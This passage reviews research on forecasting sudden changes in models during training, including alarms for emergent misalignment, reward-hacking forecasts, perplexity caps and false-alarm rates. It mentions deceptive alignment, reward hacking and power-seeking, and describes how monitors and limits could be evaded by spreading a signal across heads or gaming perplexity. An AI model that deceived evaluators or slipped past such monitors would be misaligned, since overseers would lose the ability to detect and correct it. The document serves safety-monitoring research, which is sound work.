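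In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) used a stricter limit. They added one trained vector to the activations at each layer and kept it the same for every input, so the original model had to distinguish one question from another on its own. Across 18 models and 17 tasks, average accuracy rose from 62.0% to 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for LoRA, a common fine-tuning method.

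This is strong evidence that much of the improvement on these tasks came from skills the models already had. However, a constant vector can also store new information. It worked as well as LoRA on an arbitrary lookup table that the models could only have learned during fine-tuning. Gröger and colleagues therefore count a skill as already present only if the vector also works on inputs it was not trained on. They mainly tested finished, instruction-tuned models, so their result does not settle what fine-tuning does to a checkpoint that still performs at chance.

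Fast learning is another sign that a model already had some knowledge of a fact, although some new facts may also be easy to learn. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) examined how a model learned the identifiers of medical terms. The model learned identifiers fastest when it already had some knowledge of them but could not reliably produce them. It had stopped learning these by the tenth pass through the data, but was still learning others up to the twentieth.

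### Forecasting without fine-tuning

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, look for partial ability without training the model further. They give it a solution written by an expert and measure how well it predicts each token. A model that can't solve a problem may still predict many of the steps. Each proxy metric is a weighted average:

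proxy metric = Σ m_t w_t / Σ w_t

where m_t is a measurement at token t, such as whether the model's top guess was right, and w_t is that token's weight. Suppose a model correctly predicts three common tokens, each with a weight of 0.1, but misses a rare one with a weight of 0.9. Its ordinary accuracy is 75%, but its weighted accuracy is only 25%. Patel and colleagues combined ten measurements with eight kinds of weight to make 80 metrics.

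One study tested forecasts on a single training run of OLMo-3-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. It used checkpoints up to step 80,000 to predict accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests at step 1.4 million, about 18 times as far into training. The proxy forecast had an average error of 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for a forecast from general loss and 5.5 for one from the amount of training. It was the most accurate on five of the ten tests.

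These results concern final accuracy, not the timing of a jump. On harder reasoning tests, Patel and colleagues extrapolated the metrics but did not use them to forecast accuracy. No metric worked best in every case, so a forecaster has to choose one from early data. The metrics also depend on the output layer, so very early in training they could miss information that a probe would find.

Hints can raise scores above zero too. In *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues gave models part of a worked solution, or added a stronger model's token scores to the models' own. Accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help, even in models that scored almost nothing without it. The researchers fitted one curve to both model size and amount of help, then used it to predict how larger models would do without help.

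Researchers used hints to predict the GSM8K accuracy of a model trained with 10²³ arithmetic operations, using only models from the same family trained with up to 10²⁰, a thousandth as many. The larger model scored 25.9%. The forecast was within 3 percentage points of that score, while a standard forecast from the same small models was 13 points too low. Across several model families and tests, hints reduced the median forecast error from 21 points to 4.3.

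This is a much longer range than the factor of four that Snell and colleagues achieved, but they predicted the loss at which performance starts to rise, not the accuracy of a particular larger model. Van Adrichem and colleagues also chose the shape of their curve after examining complete families of models, including the larger ones. The most accurate long-range forecast relied on a stronger model that had been shown the solutions, and such a model may not exist for an ability at the frontier. Even a good forecast for models of a given size could be wrong about an individual run, because of the random variation Baherwani and colleagues found.

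## Could these measures warn of a dangerous change in a frontier model?

Most of the evidence for early internal signals comes from harmless skills such as modular addition, copying and verb agreement. Developers of frontier models, the most capable ones at any given time, also worry about changes in conduct, such as a model starting to give harmful advice in reply to innocent questions. Emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general, is convenient to study because it can develop within a few hundred training steps. Researchers can therefore save checkpoints often and repeat the training many times.

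### A turn in the weights

In 2025, Turner and colleagues reported that a very small change to a model's weights could make it misaligned, and that the weights changed direction abruptly when this happened. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, looked for the same signal in a model with 14 billion parameters. They trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. The smallest kind consists of two lists of numbers. If v(t) is one of these lists at step t, the signal is

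turn(t) = cosine of the angle between v(t − 5) − v(t) and v(t + 5) − v(t)

This equals −1 if the list is moving in a straight line, 0 if it turns at a right angle, and +1 if it doubles back. For example, a list that goes from (0, 0) to (1, 0) to (1, 1) scores 0. The formula uses weights from five steps later, so any alarm comes at least five steps after the turn.

Rao and colleagues trained the model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. To measure behaviour, they sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions. Another model graded every answer from 0 to 100, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

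An alarm based on the signal would not have given useful advance warning. The signal spiked at about step 200 of the first round, but misaligned answers became common as soon as risky training began, which would put the spike after the change in behaviour. In the later rounds, the signal rose and fell repeatedly whether the model was getting better or worse.

This is fairly weak evidence against the original claim. Rao and colleagues tested one model, mostly on one dataset, and compared the spike in the smallest adapter with misalignment scores from a larger one. But they found the same irregular pattern in both kinds of adapter.

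They also discovered that one of their behavioural results was an artefact. At first, 40 safe examples, or five training steps, seemed to reverse the model's misalignment and prevent further risky training from bringing it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, the model could become misaligned again. Researchers therefore need to check that a change in behaviour is not a side effect of something like answer length before measuring how early a signal precedes it.

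The monitor that Nghiem and colleagues built for emergent misalignment was a much better detector, but its median lead was zero steps. Signals from the training data can give more notice. Barez and colleagues describe persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as malice or sycophancy. Before fine-tuning starts, researchers can measure how strongly the training examples point in one of these directions and flag those likely to produce the trait. This method doesn't predict when the trait will appear, and someone has to name the trait first.

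### What a warning system would need

The most successful forecasts were for induction heads, whose circuit researchers had described years earlier. Nobody is likely to have such a description of a new and dangerous ability. Other abilities also seem to have precursors. According to Barez and colleagues, models that learn by filling in hidden words developed attention to grammatical structure before their scores on a grammar test improved, and suppressing that attention delayed the improvement. In other models, circuits for recalling facts formed while factual accuracy was still flat. But in both cases, researchers already knew which ability they were studying.

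Researchers could reuse Nanda and colleagues' method across models by analysing an ability in the first model that has it, deriving a measure, and applying that measure to later models. This might help developers a generation behind the frontier, or those retraining a model with different data. It can't give warning about the first model to acquire the ability. Even in later models, the details of how the ability works may differ, just as networks that learned modular addition used different frequencies in different runs.

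Measures that can be used without knowing the mechanism behind a change could in principle detect one that nobody was looking for. The local learning coefficient did this when the regression transformer studied by Hoogland and colleagues became less robust. But such measures would not show what was changing. Barez and colleagues also note that nobody has yet used the coefficient to predict a transition before it happened.

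A warning system's thresholds have to hold when the training procedure changes. Howe's grokking alarms often failed this test, and the induction forecast needed recalibrating when training slowed down. A developer could recalibrate on small models, but would still have to show that the thresholds hold in large ones. Negative runs, in which the dangerous change never happens, are especially hard to obtain with large models. One option is to filter the relevant material out of the training data. Barez and colleagues describe models with 6.9 billion parameters that never acquired certain knowledge about biological hazards because researchers had done this. Training such models could provide realistic negative runs, but each costs about as much to train as an ordinary model of the same size.

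Readings have to be frequent enough to leave time for a response. In Howe's runs, the previous-token alarm came at a median of 84% of the way to the jump. If that proportion held in a much larger run where the ability appeared on day 60, the alarm would come nine to ten days earlier. Howe's full range would give six to 16 days' notice. Nobody has shown that the proportion holds at that scale, and some changes are far quicker. The apparent cure in the financial-advice experiment took five steps, so readings taken every ten steps could have missed it while it was happening.

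A monitor that runs during training can take frequent readings and save just those readings instead of a checkpoint for each one. At two bytes per weight, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about two terabytes, so 1,000 checkpoints would take about two petabytes. Researchers would still need some checkpoints to investigate an alarm or develop new measures, and engineers would need them to return to an earlier point in training.

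These measures vary enormously in how much computation they need. Suppose each training step uses 4 million tokens, and a monitor processes 40,000 tokens every ten steps to check one ability. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as just processing it, so the monitor adds about 0.03% to the computation used for training. Monitoring 200 abilities this way would add about 7%. The local learning coefficient takes far more computation to estimate.

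Most of these methods also need testing in reinforcement learning, where the model trains on its own outputs, so the data change as the model changes. The simulated mouse experiment is a very limited test of whether internal measures still work under these conditions.

Barez and colleagues report a more practical forecast of reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to earn high rewards while the quality of its answers falls. It uses measurements such as uncertainty in the reward model, how far the trained model has drifted, and how varied its outputs are. Its ROC-AUC is 0.82, which means that 82% of the time it gives a higher risk score to a case that leads to reward hacking than to one that doesn't. Used as an alarm with a 5% false alarm rate, it would catch only about 36% of the cases that lead to reward hacking, assuming the scores in both groups follow normal distributions with the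 same spread.

A complete system would also have to act on its readings. Barez and colleagues set out four steps: monitor a quantity, define its acceptable range in advance, intervene if it leaves that range, and retest the model. Researchers have demonstrated some of these steps separately, but no published system carries out all four at scale.

### How many alarms would be false?

Even a good alarm system gives many false alarms when most of the things it watches for are not about to happen. Suppose a developer watches for 200 abilities during one stretch of training, and five of them are about to appear. If the system detects 90% of those five on average and falsely flags 5% of the rest, it raises an average of 4.5 true alarms and 9.75 false ones (195 × 0.05), so only about a third of its alarms are correct.

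| False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 4.5 | 17.6 | 20% |
| 5% | 4.5 | 9.8 | 32% |
| 1% | 4.5 | 2.0 | 70% |
| 0.1% | 4.5 | 0.2 | 96% |

The 9% row is the highest rate compatible with Howe's 33 clean negative runs.

The system with a 5% false-alarm rate could still help a developer choose what to test. The developer could thoroughly test the 14 or so abilities that raised an alarm, instead of all 200. If that test also detected 90% of real cases and wrongly flagged 5% of the others, about four true warnings and an average of 0.5 false ones would remain. If the errors of the two stages are independent, together they would catch only 81% of the coming abilities, because each stage misses some.

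The 200 alarms may not be independent of each other either. In Billa's models, RankMe collapsed for every task at about the same time, so 200 alarms based on it would have gone off together. A change to the learning rate could also make other signals change together.

A developer can tolerate more false alarms when each one wastes less time and money. Barez and colleagues discuss forecasting whether a language model will memorise a particular passage. Missing a case means training a full model that leaks the passage, while a false alarm wastes only a cheap trial run, so it makes sense to catch as many cases as possible. If each alarm halts a frontier run, false alarms waste much more, and engineers may start to ignore them. An alarm that only triggers an extra test can be more sensitive.

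### Could frequent behavioural tests be enough?

Instead of using internal measures, a developer could test behaviour often and try hard to bring out hidden abilities, for example by fine-tuning each checkpoint before testing it. Snell and colleagues showed that fine-tuning makes a jump in ability appear in weaker models, so this approach can also give early warning. Its results are easier to interpret than most internal signals, because a model that helps with a dangerous task after brief fine-tuning is a cause for concern whatever its activations look like.

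Safety frameworks already rely on behavioural tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a simulated biological attack, in which novices try to carry out a core sequence of steps with and without a model's help. A trial with human participants is too slow to repeat every few hundred training steps, so frequent checks would have to use faster, automated tests. An internal signal could help a developer decide when to run the full trial.

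The behavioural approach is probably better at present for abilities that developers can name and test. Internal measures have so far given a tested warning for only one language-model ability, copying repeated sequences, which is easy to test for directly.

The argument is weaker for conduct. A model that can write an exploit after brief fine-tuning was at least close to having that ability. But malicious behaviour after brief fine-tuning reveals little about how the model would have behaved otherwise, because fine-tuning can itself produce bad conduct, as emergent misalignment shows. Testers therefore have to observe conduct without training the model to change it, and bad conduct may be rare. Barez and colleagues also warn that behavioural safety measures are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and testing while pursuing different aims.

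Observing a model's behaviour can help researchers forecast rare misconduct. Barez and colleagues describe a method that samples a small set of queries and finds the highest probabilities of a harmful answer. These probabilities rise predictably as the number of queries grows, so researchers can estimate the risk for up to 1,000 times as many queries. The method has helped forecast behaviours such as assisting with dangerous chemistry or taking power-seeking actions. It predicts what a finished model will do when many people use it, but it doesn't predict when a change will occur during training.

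### Perplexity as a shared limit

In late 2026, OpenAI proposed using a much simpler measure to decide when AI developers should slow down. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. For a text of N tokens,

log-perplexity = −(1/N) · Σ ln p_i

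where p_i is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token. This is the familiar loss of a language model under another name, and lower values are better. The table uses figures from OpenAI's post as summarised in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The middle column assumes natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | Model or expectation |
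|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 47% | A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Pachocki expects further transformative abilities |

Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not train past a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a specified milestone. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed the idea. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

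Perplexity measures a model's outputs, not its internals. It also averages over all the text, so it can fall smoothly while individual abilities appear suddenly. Pachocki, quoted in Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), acknowledges not knowing which abilities will appear between 0.68 and 0.70, and says developers may not be testing for them yet. The proposal therefore uses perplexity as a reason for general caution, whereas an internal measure might provide a more specific warning.

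Forecasting when models will reach a given perplexity is difficult too. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's figures for 13 models measured on the same held-out data from the company's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one.

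Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and agreed that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, the initial stage in which it learns to predict text. But this measure does not account for the reinforcement learning that follows, which teaches models to solve scientific problems and write code.

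Pretraining loss can miss large gains in capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. According to Lorica, Anthropic is concerned that a limit on pretraining would give developers an incentive to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and that developers could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

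In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. Among reasoning models with downloadable weights, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as capability at the frontier of such models (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If this also applied to the leading closed models, a cap could at most roughly halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, particularly if a cap led developers to put more effort into other methods.

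Different developers' figures are also hard to compare. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 200 on the same passage. If one splits it into 250 tokens and the other into 320, their log-perplexities are 0.80 and 0.63, although they predicted the passage equally well. Dividing by the number of characters would remove this difference, but the developers would still have to agree on which text to use.

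Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) conclude in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a perplexity limit would be good but less effective than other ways of slowing development. They think it could still be part of a wider system. Pachocki wants the milestones for moving past a limit to depend on how well people can understand and monitor models. Internal measures might contribute to those milestones, but they would first have to give reliable warnings in models of the relevant size.

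### Training against the measure

Perplexity has been a fairly reliable measure of progress partly because developers want it to be low. A limit would reverse that incentive, since a developer could benefit from a model that scores worse than its abilities warrant. Larsen and colleagues note that a model could be very capable without using the letter Z. Suppose tokens containing a Z make up 0.5% of the test text, and a developer trains a model to give each of them a probability of about two in a billion. This would raise the model's log-perplexity by about 0.1, for example from 0.70 to 0.80, while barely affecting what it can do.

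Internal measures could fail in a similar way. If engineers penalised any attention head whose previous-token score rose above an alarm threshold, training might spread the job across several heads that each stayed below it. An ability can also develop without its expected signal. Şahin and colleagues trained an altered model that developed few-shot learning without ever forming many strong induction heads.

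Developers might encounter the same problem with persona vectors. Besides using them to monitor fine-tuning, researchers have pushed a model's activations along a trait's vector during training, which limits how much of the trait the model acquires. Barez and colleagues present this as a way to prevent unwanted changes. But once engineers have used a vector to shape training, a low reading on it is weaker evidence that the trait is absent, because the model might express the trait through another direction. They would need to check behaviour, or use an internal measure that was not used in training.

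A developer can weaken an alarm without ever including it in the loss. Suppose engineers discard every run that raises an alarm and try again until one does not. With 90% detection and 5% false alarms, the result depends on how often the training procedure produces the dangerous ability:

| Share of all runs that acquire the ability | Average number of attempts | Chance that the accepted run has the ability |
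|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 10% |
| 95% | 7 | 67% |

In the second case, most runs that pass have the ability, because repeated attempts select for runs that the alarm misses. Changing the training data or procedure after an alarm is therefore safer than retraining with another random seed. A second measure, not used in training or in choosing runs, could catch some of the remaining cases, but only if it does not miss the same runs as the first.
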